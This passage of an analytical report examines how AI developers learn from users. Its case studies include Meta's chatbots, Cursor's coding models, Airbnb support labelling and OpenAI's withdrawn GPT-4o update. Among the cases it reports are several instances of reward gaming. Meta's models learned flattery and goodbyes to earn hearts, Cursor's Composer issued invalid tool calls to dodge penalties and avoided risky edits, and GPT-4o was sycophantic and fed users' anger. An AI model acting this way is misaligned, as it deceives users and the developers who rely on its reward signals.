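| Thumbs-up, thumbs-down or emoji | Explicit | Few people click, and some are only being polite |
| Choice between two answers | Explicit | People may choose the more flattering one |
| Accepting or ignoring a suggestion | Implicit | People sometimes accept code and then delete it |
| The user's final, edited version | Implicit | The user may have settled for a quick fix |
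| Follow-up message | Implicit | A complaint may be about an earlier answer |
| Whether the code ran | Implicit | Code can run and still do the wrong thing |
| The mix of requests | Neither | It shows what people ask for, not what a good answer is |

The developer also has to decide which user actions count as accepting or rejecting a suggestion. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open reproduction of a method from the code editor Cursor. If the programmer presses Tab, the software records the suggestion as accepted. If ten seconds pass or the programmer edits something else, it records a rejection, even if the programmer had only stopped to think. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports 20 percent more "accepted and retained characters" from a new model, a stricter measure that excludes code programmers accept and then delete.

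### From a conversation log to a new model

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe the whole process for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their team at Meta started from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, the company's own family of language models, and took it through 15 versions. Each cycle after the public launch had roughly these steps:

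1. Log: the apps record conversations with the current model.
2. Remove personal data: software looks for details that could identify someone and keeps them out of the later steps. It also filters out unsafe material.
3. Select: the team discards near-duplicates and balances the rest. No single character can supply more than 3 percent of the conversations, and at least 10 percent must be opening exchanges.
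4. Label: paid annotators compare two possible replies and pick the more engaging one. The team uses their choices to train a reward model, which can then score any reply.
5. Train: candidate models write several replies to each logged prompt, and the reward model picks the best one for the new model to imitate. Reinforcement learning follows.
6. Test: in an A/B test, about 10 percent of traffic goes to the new model and another 10 percent to the current one, usually for a week.
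7. Release: if the results are good, the new model replaces the old one, and its conversations start the next cycle.

The reward model learns from a formula that turns two scores into a probability. If r_A and r_B are the scores of replies A and B, then:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If the reward model scores response A at 2 and response B at 1, it predicts a 73 percent chance that the annotator will prefer A. If the annotator picks A, training widens the gap between the scores slightly. If the annotator picks B, training pushes about 2.7 times as hard to narrow the gap, because the prediction was further off.

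Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73 percent. Scores for different prompts therefore aren't comparable. Meta's team ran into this problem when it looked for difficult prompts by picking those with the lowest average scores. Long conversations tended to score low whatever their quality, and the method selected four times too many role-playing and romantic chats. The team switched to picking prompts where the scores of different replies varied most.

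Users supply the prompts in this pipeline, and paid annotators make most of the judgements. Nie and colleagues also trained small models to predict users' reactions, but concluded that these signals were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. People often give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the model is thanking them or saying good night, so a model trained on those clicks would learn flattery. They also tend to skip the rating when the model asks a clarifying question and rate the final answer instead, so training on their ratings would teach a model to write at length rather than ask. The team used two predictions only to help choose examples in the fifth step: whether the user would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs-up.

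### What Meta's chatbots gained

Meta released eight versions after the public launch in July 2024, and seven of them raised engagement in A/B tests. The best results were rises of 8.8 percent in breadth (roughly how regularly people used the characters) and 19.4 percent in depth (how much they used them when they did). Some of this came from sources other than user data. Image generation, for instance, raised breadth by 1.7 percent when the team first added it.

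A separate test gives clearer evidence that fresh logs help. The team trained two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with older versions. The model trained on the fresh prompts had 10.6 percent more depth and 1.6 percent more breadth.

The one failure came from optimising too hard. The reward model scored the twelfth version's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7 percent of the time on users' conversations, but only 43.7 percent on conversations from inside the company. Depth then fell by 2.9 percent in the A/B test. The team now treats a win rate above 65 percent as a warning.

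On tests outside the product, the seventh version did worse than the Llama model it came from, scoring 50.5 percent against 68.0 on a set of hard mathematics problems and 66.6 percent against 86.0 on a programming test. That version predates the public launch, so the drop reflects tuning for social chat more than the use of customers' data. The team used later logs to find and fix specific weaknesses. For example, the model often answered in English when people wrote in Hindi, and training on corrected examples cut the failure rate on a hard test set from 75 to 1.5 percent. This was a gain in ability, but stronger models could already converse in Hindi.

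Han and colleagues, also at Meta, tried the direct approach that the CharacterFlywheel team avoided. In the Meta AI chatbot, users put a heart on about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts.

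They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, changing only the weight given to predicted hearts alongside helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

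The 28 percent rise is small in absolute terms, from 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to about 128. The 9.7 percent rise is less certain than its p-value of 0.034 implies, because the calculation treats every prompt as an independent trial. But Meta assigned whole users to each version, and one enthusiastic user can send many prompts.

The models mostly became more cheerful. The largest gains in hearts came in role-playing, relationship support and casual company. Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages with the word "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one, so the models learned to say goodbye. The model trained with the highest weight on hearts gave one user who typed gibberish a new farewell every turn. Both models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. Training on user feedback earned the models more hearts but lowered their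 helpfulness score, which was based on expert annotators' preferences.

### Learning from the code that programmers keep

Programmers give a better signal, because they usually need the code to work and will fix it if it doesn't. Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward in simplified form. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

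0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore maximizes its reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. The average reward for a suggestion is 0.15 when that chance is 40 percent and -0.15 when it is 10 percent. Users' reactions go out of date when the weights change, as rollouts do in other reinforcement learning, so Cursor releases a new version and collects fresh data every 1.5 to 2 hours.

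The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. For the same number of requests, users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions. The model may also have become better at writing code, but these figures don't show that.

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used programmers' corrections instead of their clicks as training data. At Tencent, a Chinese technology company, over 10,000 people a day used a code-completion tool. When the tool made a suggestion, Echo recorded the text on either side of the cursor. It then tracked the file until the programmer changed that surrounding text or moved to another file, and took whatever code now filled the gap as the right answer. A stronger language model trimmed this code to the next logical piece, and further checks removed faulty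 code and passwords. The team then trained a 6.7-billion-parameter model to produce the trimmed code from the original context.

The acceptance rate rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent over five months, with a training set of 50,000 examples. The model's share of all code rose much less, from 35.2 to 38.3 percent. As with Tab, some of the improvement may have come from making fewer unwanted suggestions, since about one example in eleven taught the model to write nothing. The team also changed the pipeline during those months, so the before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the corrections from that of better filtering.

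Echo's gains carried over to users outside Tencent, among whom the acceptance rate was 37.6 percent, compared with 25.0 percent for a model without this training. But these users were using the same product for the same task. Dong and colleagues deliberately gave little weight to public programming benchmarks, arguing that they miss the private code and odd requirements of real work. That is a sensible choice for a product team, but it leaves open whether the model became a better programmer in general.

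Cursor has since applied its method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how each training cycle turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates the weights and checks the result on a set of tests. Cursor can release a new version about every five hours. In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

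Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards. The team had been discarding examples in which the agent made an invalid request to a tool, so these requests never lowered the reward. Composer began making invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, and the team fixed this by counting them as failures. Later, Composer started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The team changed the reward after monitoring showed that edits were becoming rarer.

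A later version, Composer 2.5, rivalled GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on coding benchmarks at a much lower price, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. These results are evidence of ability outside Cursor's product, but it's hard to say how much of that ability came from user interactions. Composer 2.5 is based on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and Cursor's team says that models like Composer are trained mainly on simulated programming tasks.

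### Support staff who label as they work

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Airbnb that is unusual because it compares two ways of collecting labels. The "agents" in the title are human support staff. A model searched the company's documents and drafted two replies to each customer. The employee marked which reply was better, whether they had used it and why, which documents were relevant, and what information was missing. Forty employees did this for more than 5,000 cases alongside their normal work.

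The table compares the original system with two retrained ones. One learned from "offline" labels, which people had added to old logs and simulated cases, and the other learned from labels that staff added during live work.

| Measure | Original | Offline labels | Live labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found in the top 75 | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Top eight documents that were relevant | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
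| Helpfulness score | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Correctness score | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

On these measures, offline labels alone produced between about half and 70 percent of the improvement. The test cases came from the live labelling, which probably favours the system that trained on it. The offline labels also relied partly on customer logs, so the comparison shows what live labelling adds, not what a company would lose without customers. Live labelling had a clearer advantage in speed, since each update took weeks rather than the three months needed for the offline process.

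Training on staff preferences had a drawback similar to that of training on Meta's hearts. When the team trained only on replies that staff clearly preferred, helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the score for citing the right documents fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When the team kept only the preferred replies that staff had also used, helpfulness rose less, to 0.718, but the citation score rose to 0.137. Staff may have judged replies more carefully when choosing which to use than which they liked, because they were responsible for what they sent to customers. The team repeated the training on several other models, and the effect on helpfulness was mixed for the largest, which had 70 billion parameters.

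### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update also changed how the model used its memory of a user and added fresher data.

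Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstruct the decision from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In A/B tests of several candidates for the update, users preferred the answers from one known internally as HH and were more likely to come back the next day. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it praised people and prolonged conversations too much. OpenAI chose HH based on the test results and finished releasing it on 25 April.

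Complaints began at once. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. More worryingly, OpenAI also found that the model would feed people's anger or encourage them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday the company changed the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

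OpenAI first explained publicly, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer, more cautious account a few days later, it said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they seemed to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought users' ratings had probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are blunter, reporting that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. Neither account mentions a test that removed the ratings and kept the other changes, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

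The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured whether users liked the model, and the new reward encouraged the same thing. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well on both. A separate test for sycophancy might have caught it, but OpenAI didn't yet require one before a release. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics looked good. It also said it would let volunteers try some updates early, take its expert testers' impressions more seriously and weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

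Withdrawing HH solved only part of the problem. Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and one of those was the March version that OpenAI had just restored. The company kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025, three of whom died. HH was available for only a few days, so it is unlikely to account for most of these cases.

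GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, but some users found it cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new version wasn't connecting with users and set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. In a December memo, Altman asked for "better use of user signals", Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*. OpenAI also considered requests for GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, according to Fortune (2026), and gave users a setting for it. The company continued to learn from users, with added checks on what it learned.

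Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* that ChatGPT showed people two answers side by side millions of times a day, and that OpenAI used their choices to train GPT-4o. People involved in the training credited this method with much of the model's popularity. But pre-release versions trained heavily on such choices showed little improvement on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning.

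## How much user data adds to frontier capability

OpenAI and Anthropic both tell users that sharing their conversations makes the models more capable. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that shared content improves the models' "general capabilities and safety" as well as their answers to the user's own problems. Anthropic told users in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that their data would help future models with coding, analysis and reasoning. Neither company says how large the improvement is. Companies' published experiments mostly show improvements to products rather than to frontier capability, so estimates of how much user data adds to frontier capability have to rely on indirect evidence.

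### Why the effect could be large

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg made an older version of this argument in *Inside the Black Box* (1982). He distinguished "learning by using" a product from what a manufacturer learns by making it. His main example was aircraft. Engineers could test a new jet engine on the ground, but they learned only from years of service how its parts wore out and how often it needed an overhaul. Some of this knowledge went into later designs, and some only changed how airlines ran the aircraft they already had.

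An AI developer's customers bring it tasks that its staff would not think to write, such as repairing a spreadsheet full of undocumented formulas. They also run into failures that are too rare for ordinary testing to catch reliably. Suppose a model deletes the wrong file once in every 100,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks has about a 1 percent chance of catching the fault, but on a service that handles 100 million tasks a day, it will occur about 1,000 times daily.

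Long sessions with coding agents may be the most valuable source of user data. A programmer who spends an afternoon correcting an agent leaves a record of where it went wrong and what a competent person did instead. Hiring programmers to produce such records would be expensive, but customers produce them while paying the AI company. One analyst in a SemiAnalysis discussion reported by 许 said that the top 1 percent of companies spend as much as $100,000 a year per employee on AI.

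### Which conversations a developer may train on

Many of those heavy users are business customers, and developers generally promise not to train on business data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not make the same promise for personal accounts.

OpenAI may train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out or chooses a temporary chat. Anthropic asks users of its Free, Pro and Max plans whether it may train on their data, including data from Claude Code, its coding agent. It keeps the data for five years if the user agrees and for 30 days otherwise. A July 2026 revision kept this choice, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

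Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that when a user has the Keep Activity setting on, Google can train on their chats, and human reviewers read some of them. When the setting is off, Google keeps chats for 72 hours and doesn't train on them. But if the user sends feedback, Google can use it along with the last 24 hours of chats.

For business products, the default is instead not to train on customer data. OpenAI and Google need the customer's permission to train on business data. Anthropic's consumer terms don't apply to its business plans, to its API, which lets other companies' software use its models, or to customers who use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud. In *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, Google makes a similar promise for paid use of its own models.

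Some business customers go further and ask for zero data retention, meaning the developer doesn't store their requests at all. OpenAI offers this to eligible companies and otherwise keeps API data for about 30 days to watch for abuse, according to BAA Atlas' *Does ChatGPT train on your data?*. Such terms seem to matter commercially. Mowshowitz mentions data retention issues with Anthropic's Fable model when explaining the company's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026.

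No developer publishes the share of its traffic that it may train on, but revenue gives a rough idea. PitchBook (2026) put businesses at 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in June, which leaves 20 percent for consumers. SemiAnalysis put consumers at 40 percent of OpenAI's revenue. Consumers' share of traffic is probably higher, because subscriptions are much cheaper per token than the API. By SemiAnalysis's estimate, a $200 monthly Anthropic plan allows usage that would cost $8,000 through the API. A subscriber who used a tenth of that allowance would get four times as much usage per dollar as an API customer. If c is consumers' share of revenue and k is their usage per dollar relative to businesses, then:

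consumers' share of paid traffic = ck ÷ (ck + 1 − c)

| Developer | Share of revenue from consumers | Share of traffic if k = 1 | Share of traffic if k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 40% | 40% | 73% |

If users allowed training on half of this consumer traffic, Anthropic could train on 10 to 25 percent of its paid traffic and OpenAI on 20 to 36 percent. That share is a guess, and counting free users would raise both companies' figures, especially OpenAI's. Developers also don't train on everything they are allowed to. In the hypothetical disclosure by Larsen and Dean, traffic that feeds into training uses about a tenth of the compute that serves customers.

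The traffic excluded from training is probably richer in expert work. SemiAnalysis estimates that coding brings in over 70 percent of frontier developers' API revenue. Developers can still train on some professional coding, since one of the analysts had spoken to start-ups that save money by buying personal subscriptions on a company card. But the developers are trying to move business customers to the API, where SemiAnalysis puts Anthropic's gross margin at 85 percent or more. Each customer who moves gives the developer more money for research but less training data.

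The rules restrict training on user data more than they restrict learning from it in other ways. Google, for example, doesn't train its Workspace models on business users' ratings, but it does use them to spot trends and fix bugs. Engineers who see that an agent keeps failing at a certain kind of task can write similar tasks without copying any customer's data. A good part of what Rosenberg described could therefore continue even under a strict ban on training, though nobody has measured how much.

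### What search engines gained from more data

Search engines have used their users' clicks to improve results for decades. Economists have closely studied how much this helps because it bears on whether Google owes its dominance to its data.

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) tracked for a year how often people clicked on the top result for 43,991 search terms that were new to the records of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. It counted only the changes in clicks that came from Bing putting a different page at the top, because people who search for a news event early may click more than those who search later, whatever Bing shows them.

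Each doubling of the number of searches for a term raised the click-through rate by about half a percentage point, whether from 100 searches to 200 or from 1,000 to 2,000. An earlier study by He and colleagues found a slightly larger effect. With access to all of Google's data, Bing's average click-through rate would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. Allcott and colleagues consider this part of their work more speculative than the rest, because it extrapolates from new search terms to popular ones and relies on strong assumptions about why clicks change.

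They also simulated a rule forcing Google to share its data with Bing, and Google's share of the American desktop market stayed at 88.9 percent. Better data improved Bing's results only a little, and users hardly responded to better results. In an experiment, they reversed the order of Bing's results for some participants and found no statistically significant drop in Bing's use, although their data are consistent with a fall of up to 9 percentage points.

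*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) found more value in extra data. For the study, Cliqz, a small German search engine, ran 5,000 queries through the same algorithm with 12 different amounts of user data, from 0.1 percent to all of what it had. People then rated a sample of the results without knowing where they came from. For popular queries, quality stopped improving at about 20 percent of the data, and Cliqz did about as well as Google. For rare queries, Cliqz did much worse than Google, and its results were still improving when it used all its data. Each rare query was typed about once a week, but together they made up 74 percent of the traffic.

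The two studies are compatible. Cliqz had far less data than Bing, so it was on the steeper part of the curve.

### How far this applies to language models

A search engine learns mostly from clicks on results for the same query or similar ones. A language model can generalise more widely, so one person's debugging session might improve its work on different code. That would make each session more useful, but it would also make user data easier to replace, since the model can learn some of the same skills from textbooks, public code and synthetic tasks.

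Long requests to agents resemble rare queries, because hardly any two are alike. The Cliqz results would then suggest that developers are still some way from having enough data. In *Complementarities in learning from data*, Schäfer and Sapi (2023) used data from Yahoo and found that more data on each user made learning across users more efficient, which is another reason to expect continued gains. By analogy, a coding session with hundreds of connected steps could be more useful for training than hundreds of unrelated questions.

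The weakest part of the comparison is that these economists measured clicks, which show whether people found the page they wanted. That is closer to product quality than to frontier capability. GPT-4o's weak gains in science and reasoning from training on users' choices also suggest that user data improves products more than capability. But that was one kind of feedback on a chatbot, and records of expert agentic work might add more to capability.

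If the returns are logarithmic for language models too, a developer that went from 100 million useful sessions to 200 million would gain only as much as one that went from 1 million to 2 million. User data could then have contributed a lot in total, even if the data from an extra dollar of deployment spending contributed very little. OpenAI already has hundreds of millions of users and is probably in this position for ordinary chat. It may have far fewer records of expert work lasting many hours, so extra deployment for that kind of work could still be quite informative.

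### What developers pay for data instead

Developers also buy data, increasingly in the form of reinforcement learning environments. An environment is a simulated workspace, such as a copy of a software project, with a task for the model and an automatic way to score the result. SemiAnalysis, an outside firm, estimated in July 2026 that frontier developers' budgets for such data would total well over $10 billion that year, and that they were paying more than $10,000 for a single top-quality coding task. For comparison, $10 billion is a fifth of what OpenAI alone planned to spend on compute that year.

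A developer that pays $10,000 for a task presumably expects it to be worth at least that much, and must have been unable to get an equally good one for less from its own logs. That is plausible, because logs rarely include a reliable way to check the answer. To turn a programmer's request into an environment, the developer would need permission, a copy of the project and a set of tests.

Where user data can replace purchased data, they are worth no more than the purchased data would cost. If a year of logs could replace 10,000 of the most expensive tasks, the logs would save the developer $100 million, minus the cost of processing them. Without the logs, the developer would have to spend that much more but would lose hardly any capability, provided it could find enough engineers to write the tasks.

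This limit doesn't hold for failures that nobody knows about yet, because a developer can't pay contractors for examples of them. Logs may also make purchased data more useful by showing which tasks to buy. If so, a developer could have a large data budget and still find user data very valuable. The $10,000 price applies only to the best tasks, so it is weak evidence of the average value of purchased data or user data.

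User conversations have a modest place in the companies' own descriptions of their training data. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists public information from the internet, data from partners, and material that its researchers provide or generate. Google says the training data for its foundational language models is mostly public web pages. But most of that material is used in pre-training, and a much smaller set of examples can have a large effect in post-training.

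The market for environments suggests that a well-funded developer could buy replacements for much of what it learns from users, at least for coding. Some of the money for those purchases comes from customers, but it already counts as part of the revenue channel and shouldn't count again as a benefit of user data.

### What rivals learn from a deployed model

Deployment also gives information to competitors. A rival can query a model and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

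In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said all three targeted Claude's strongest abilities, including coding, the use of software tools and agentic reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

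Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, account metadata and information from industry partners. It has a stake in the findings because it competes with these companies and cites the campaigns as a reason for stricter limits on chip exports. The number of exchanges it reports doesn't show how much the rivals' models improved.

Distillation on this scale can be cheap. If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges produced 5,000 tokens at $25 per million, the output would have cost about $1.6 million, or roughly 1 percent of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research compute in a year.

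An experiment in search shows that a leader's output can help a weaker competitor. Lei, Chen and Sen (2024), in *Trade-offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, worked with a company whose search product drew on a leading engine's autocomplete suggestions. Over 108 days, they randomly varied which of more than 2 million users had access to those suggestions. Removing access lowered the click-through rate on suggestions by 4.6 percent, according to the summary by Klein and colleagues. The company used the leader's output directly, so this is only a loose parallel to training a model on it.

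A model trained to copy Claude's abilities narrows the gap to the frontier but doesn't advance it, because Claude already has those abilities. Such a model might eventually surpass Claude. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and a model trained on such grades can find solutions that Claude would not have written. But it would still have to surpass the leading models to advance the frontier.

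Evidence that distillation lets followers skip research is thin. The split between experiments and final training runs is consistent with this at MiniMax but not at Z.ai. Denain and Wu give little weight to the fact that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, since the model could have learned to do this from AI-written text on the web.

Close followers may still advance the frontier indirectly by pushing the leaders to move faster. If rivals catch up in three months instead of nine, a leader needs a new model sooner and has more reason to spend on research.

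Distillation puts pressure on a leading developer to keep improving, but it also leaves the developer with less to spend on research. Suppose a model brings in a surplus of $1 billion a month while it is ahead and almost nothing afterwards. Shortening its lead from nine months to three would cut the money for its successor from $9 billion to $3 billion. Distillation could therefore speed up leading developers' research or slow it down, depending on whether motivation or money limits that research.

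The financial loss doesn't seem to have been severe so far. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, just after it reported the campaigns. It is harder to tell whether the followers have made the leaders work faster, because OpenAI and Anthropic were already competing intensely with each other.

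## Video games and the first deep learning hardware

Usage data mostly help the company that collects them, but a better chip can help anyone who buys one, including researchers who did nothing to fund it. Video games provide the one completed example of this. Gamers bought millions of graphics cards, Nvidia used the money to develop more flexible chips, and researchers then found that these chips were very good at training neural networks.

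### Why games and neural networks need the same arithmetic

A 3D game stores each object as a mesh of triangles. To show the object from a new angle, the graphics chip recalculates the position of every corner. One coordinate of the new position is:

new x = a·x + b·y + c·z + d

The numbers a to d describe the change of viewpoint and are the same for every corner of the object. The chip also works out a colour for each pixel, often by multiplying the colour of a surface by the brightness of the light on it. For a 1920 by 1080 screen at 60 frames a second, it has to do this about 124 million times a second. No pixel's colour depends on its neighbour's result, so the chip can work on thousands of pixels at once.

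A unit in a neural network does a similar calculation with a longer list of numbers:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Here the x's are inputs, the w's are weights and f is a simple function. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 units needs about 45 million multiplications for one example, and none of them depends on the result of another. Training repeats this for millions of examples, and the step that adjusts the weights is mostly the same kind of multiplication.

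An ordinary processor, or CPU, is poorly suited to this work because it uses much of its area for memory and control circuits, which help it run long sequences of varied instructions. GPUs devote many more of their transistors to arithmetic, as Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) explain in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*.

### From drawing to general computing

Early graphics chips could carry out only a fixed set of drawing operations. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and former chief executive, describes how that changed in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*:

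1. Nvidia made its chips programmable, so that game developers could write small programs to colour each pixel. The GeForce 3 of 2001 was its first card of this kind.
2. It added 32-bit floating-point numbers, a standard format in scientific computing. Researchers who had been writing software for CPUs began to try GPUs.
3. It released Cg, a programming language for graphics that resembled the widely used language C.
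4. It launched CUDA, which lets programmers use a GPU for any calculation, in November 2006. Programmers could download the tools in 2007.

Before CUDA, a researcher who wanted to run a calculation on a graphics card had to write it as a drawing task. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) mentions several groups that did this for neural networks from about 2005. The programs were hard to write and harder to debug, and the early gains in speed were fairly modest.

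### Who paid for CUDA

CUDA had no obvious buyers at first. Developers wanted to write for a chip that many people owned, but people would buy the chip only if it had useful software. In a graduation speech, Huang (2023) said that Nvidia solved this problem by putting CUDA on its GeForce graphics cards, which gamers were already buying.

Huang told the podcast that CUDA raised Nvidia's costs by 50 percent at a time when its gross margin was 35 percent. On those figures, the cost of a card that sold for $100 would have risen from $65 to $97.50, leaving almost no gross profit. Nvidia's accounts show a smaller drop, from a gross margin of about 46 percent in the year to January 2008 to about 34 percent the year after. CUDA was clearly expensive, but some of that drop had other causes, including the recession and a charge of nearly $200 million for faulty laptop chips, and nobody outside Nvidia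 can say how much CUDA cost. Huang also remembers Nvidia's market value falling to about $1.5 billion, but its share price and share count suggest a low of around $3 billion.

According to Huang, gamers would pay only a certain price for a card, whatever it cost to make. So their money covered the graphics chip, while Nvidia's shareholders paid for CUDA by accepting lower profits. Stephen Witt, who wrote a biography of Huang, told Fortune (2025) that Nvidia built this technology "without any customers" and that its share price fell or stagnated for ten years. The gaming business kept the company going in the meantime.

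Sales to gamers also spread the fixed cost of designing a chip over many more cards. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) puts the usual cost of developing a new chip at $30 million to $80 million. Divided among 5 million gamers, that is $6 to $16 each, before manufacturing costs. If the only buyers had been 10,000 researchers, it would have been $3,000 to $8,000 each.

### Three experiments with gaming cards

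Raina and colleagues at Stanford used a GeForce GTX 280, a graphics card that had gone on sale in June 2008 for $649 and soon sold for $499. They wanted to train networks with 100 million weights, when comparable published networks had fewer than 4 million. The main obstacle was moving data on and off the card. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, and only 0.5 percent of that time was spent on arithmetic. They therefore kept the weights on the card permanently and sent it training examples in large batches.

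The graphics card was 12.9 times as fast as a dual-core CPU running well-tuned software on the smallest network, and 72.6 times as fast on the largest. Processing a million examples with the largest network took 29 minutes instead of about 35 hours. But the speedup was only about tenfold for networks in which each unit took input from a small patch of an image, because these networks split the work into many small matrices.

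Cireşan and colleagues used the same model of card to train a network to read handwritten digits. The network was plain and the training method decades old, but the network was unusually large, with 12 million weights. It misread 0.35 percent of 10,000 test digits, compared with 0.39 percent for the best previous result, which came from a more complex method. Training took 114.5 hours. The card ran the main calculations 40 times as fast as a CPU, which would have needed about six months.

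In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition. Entries had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million labelled examples. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3 percent of the test images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Witt says in WNYC Studios' *Why the Tech Giant Nvidia May Own the Future* that Krizhevsky trained it in his bedroom on two gaming cards of the kind sold in ordinary shops.

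AlexNet was trained on GTX 580 cards, which started at $499 each, although the 3-gigabyte version cost somewhat more. Training took five to six days. If each card was 40 to 50 times as fast as a CPU, a single CPU would have needed well over a year. After AlexNet won, most computer vision researchers switched to deep neural networks, and many of them bought Nvidia cards to do so.

### When data centres overtook games

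AI was a very small part of Nvidia's business at the time of these experiments. Its revenue was $3.3 billion in the year to January 2010, and it didn't report gaming or data centres separately. The table uses its later annual reports, with fiscal years ending in January. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Data Center Revenue Reached $193.7 Billion in Fiscal 2026* (2026) gives the figures in the last row.

| Fiscal year | Gaming revenue | Data-centre revenue | Data-centre revenue per $1 of gaming |
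|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.5 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.13 |
| 2016 | $2.8 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.12 |
| 2019 | $6.2 billion | $2.9 billion | $0.47 |
| 2022 | $12.5 billion | $10.6 billion | $0.85 |
| 2023 | $9.1 billion | $15.0 billion | $1.65 |
| 2024 | $10.4 billion | $47.5 billion | $4.55 |
| 2026 | $16.0 billion | $193.7 billion | $12.08 |

Nvidia's data centre revenue first exceeded its gaming revenue in a single quarter in mid-2020, helped by the purchase of Mellanox, a networking equipment maker. It first did so for a full year in fiscal 2023, partly because gaming revenue fell 27 percent. That fiscal year began in early 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Gaming was therefore the larger business for about a decade after AlexNet.

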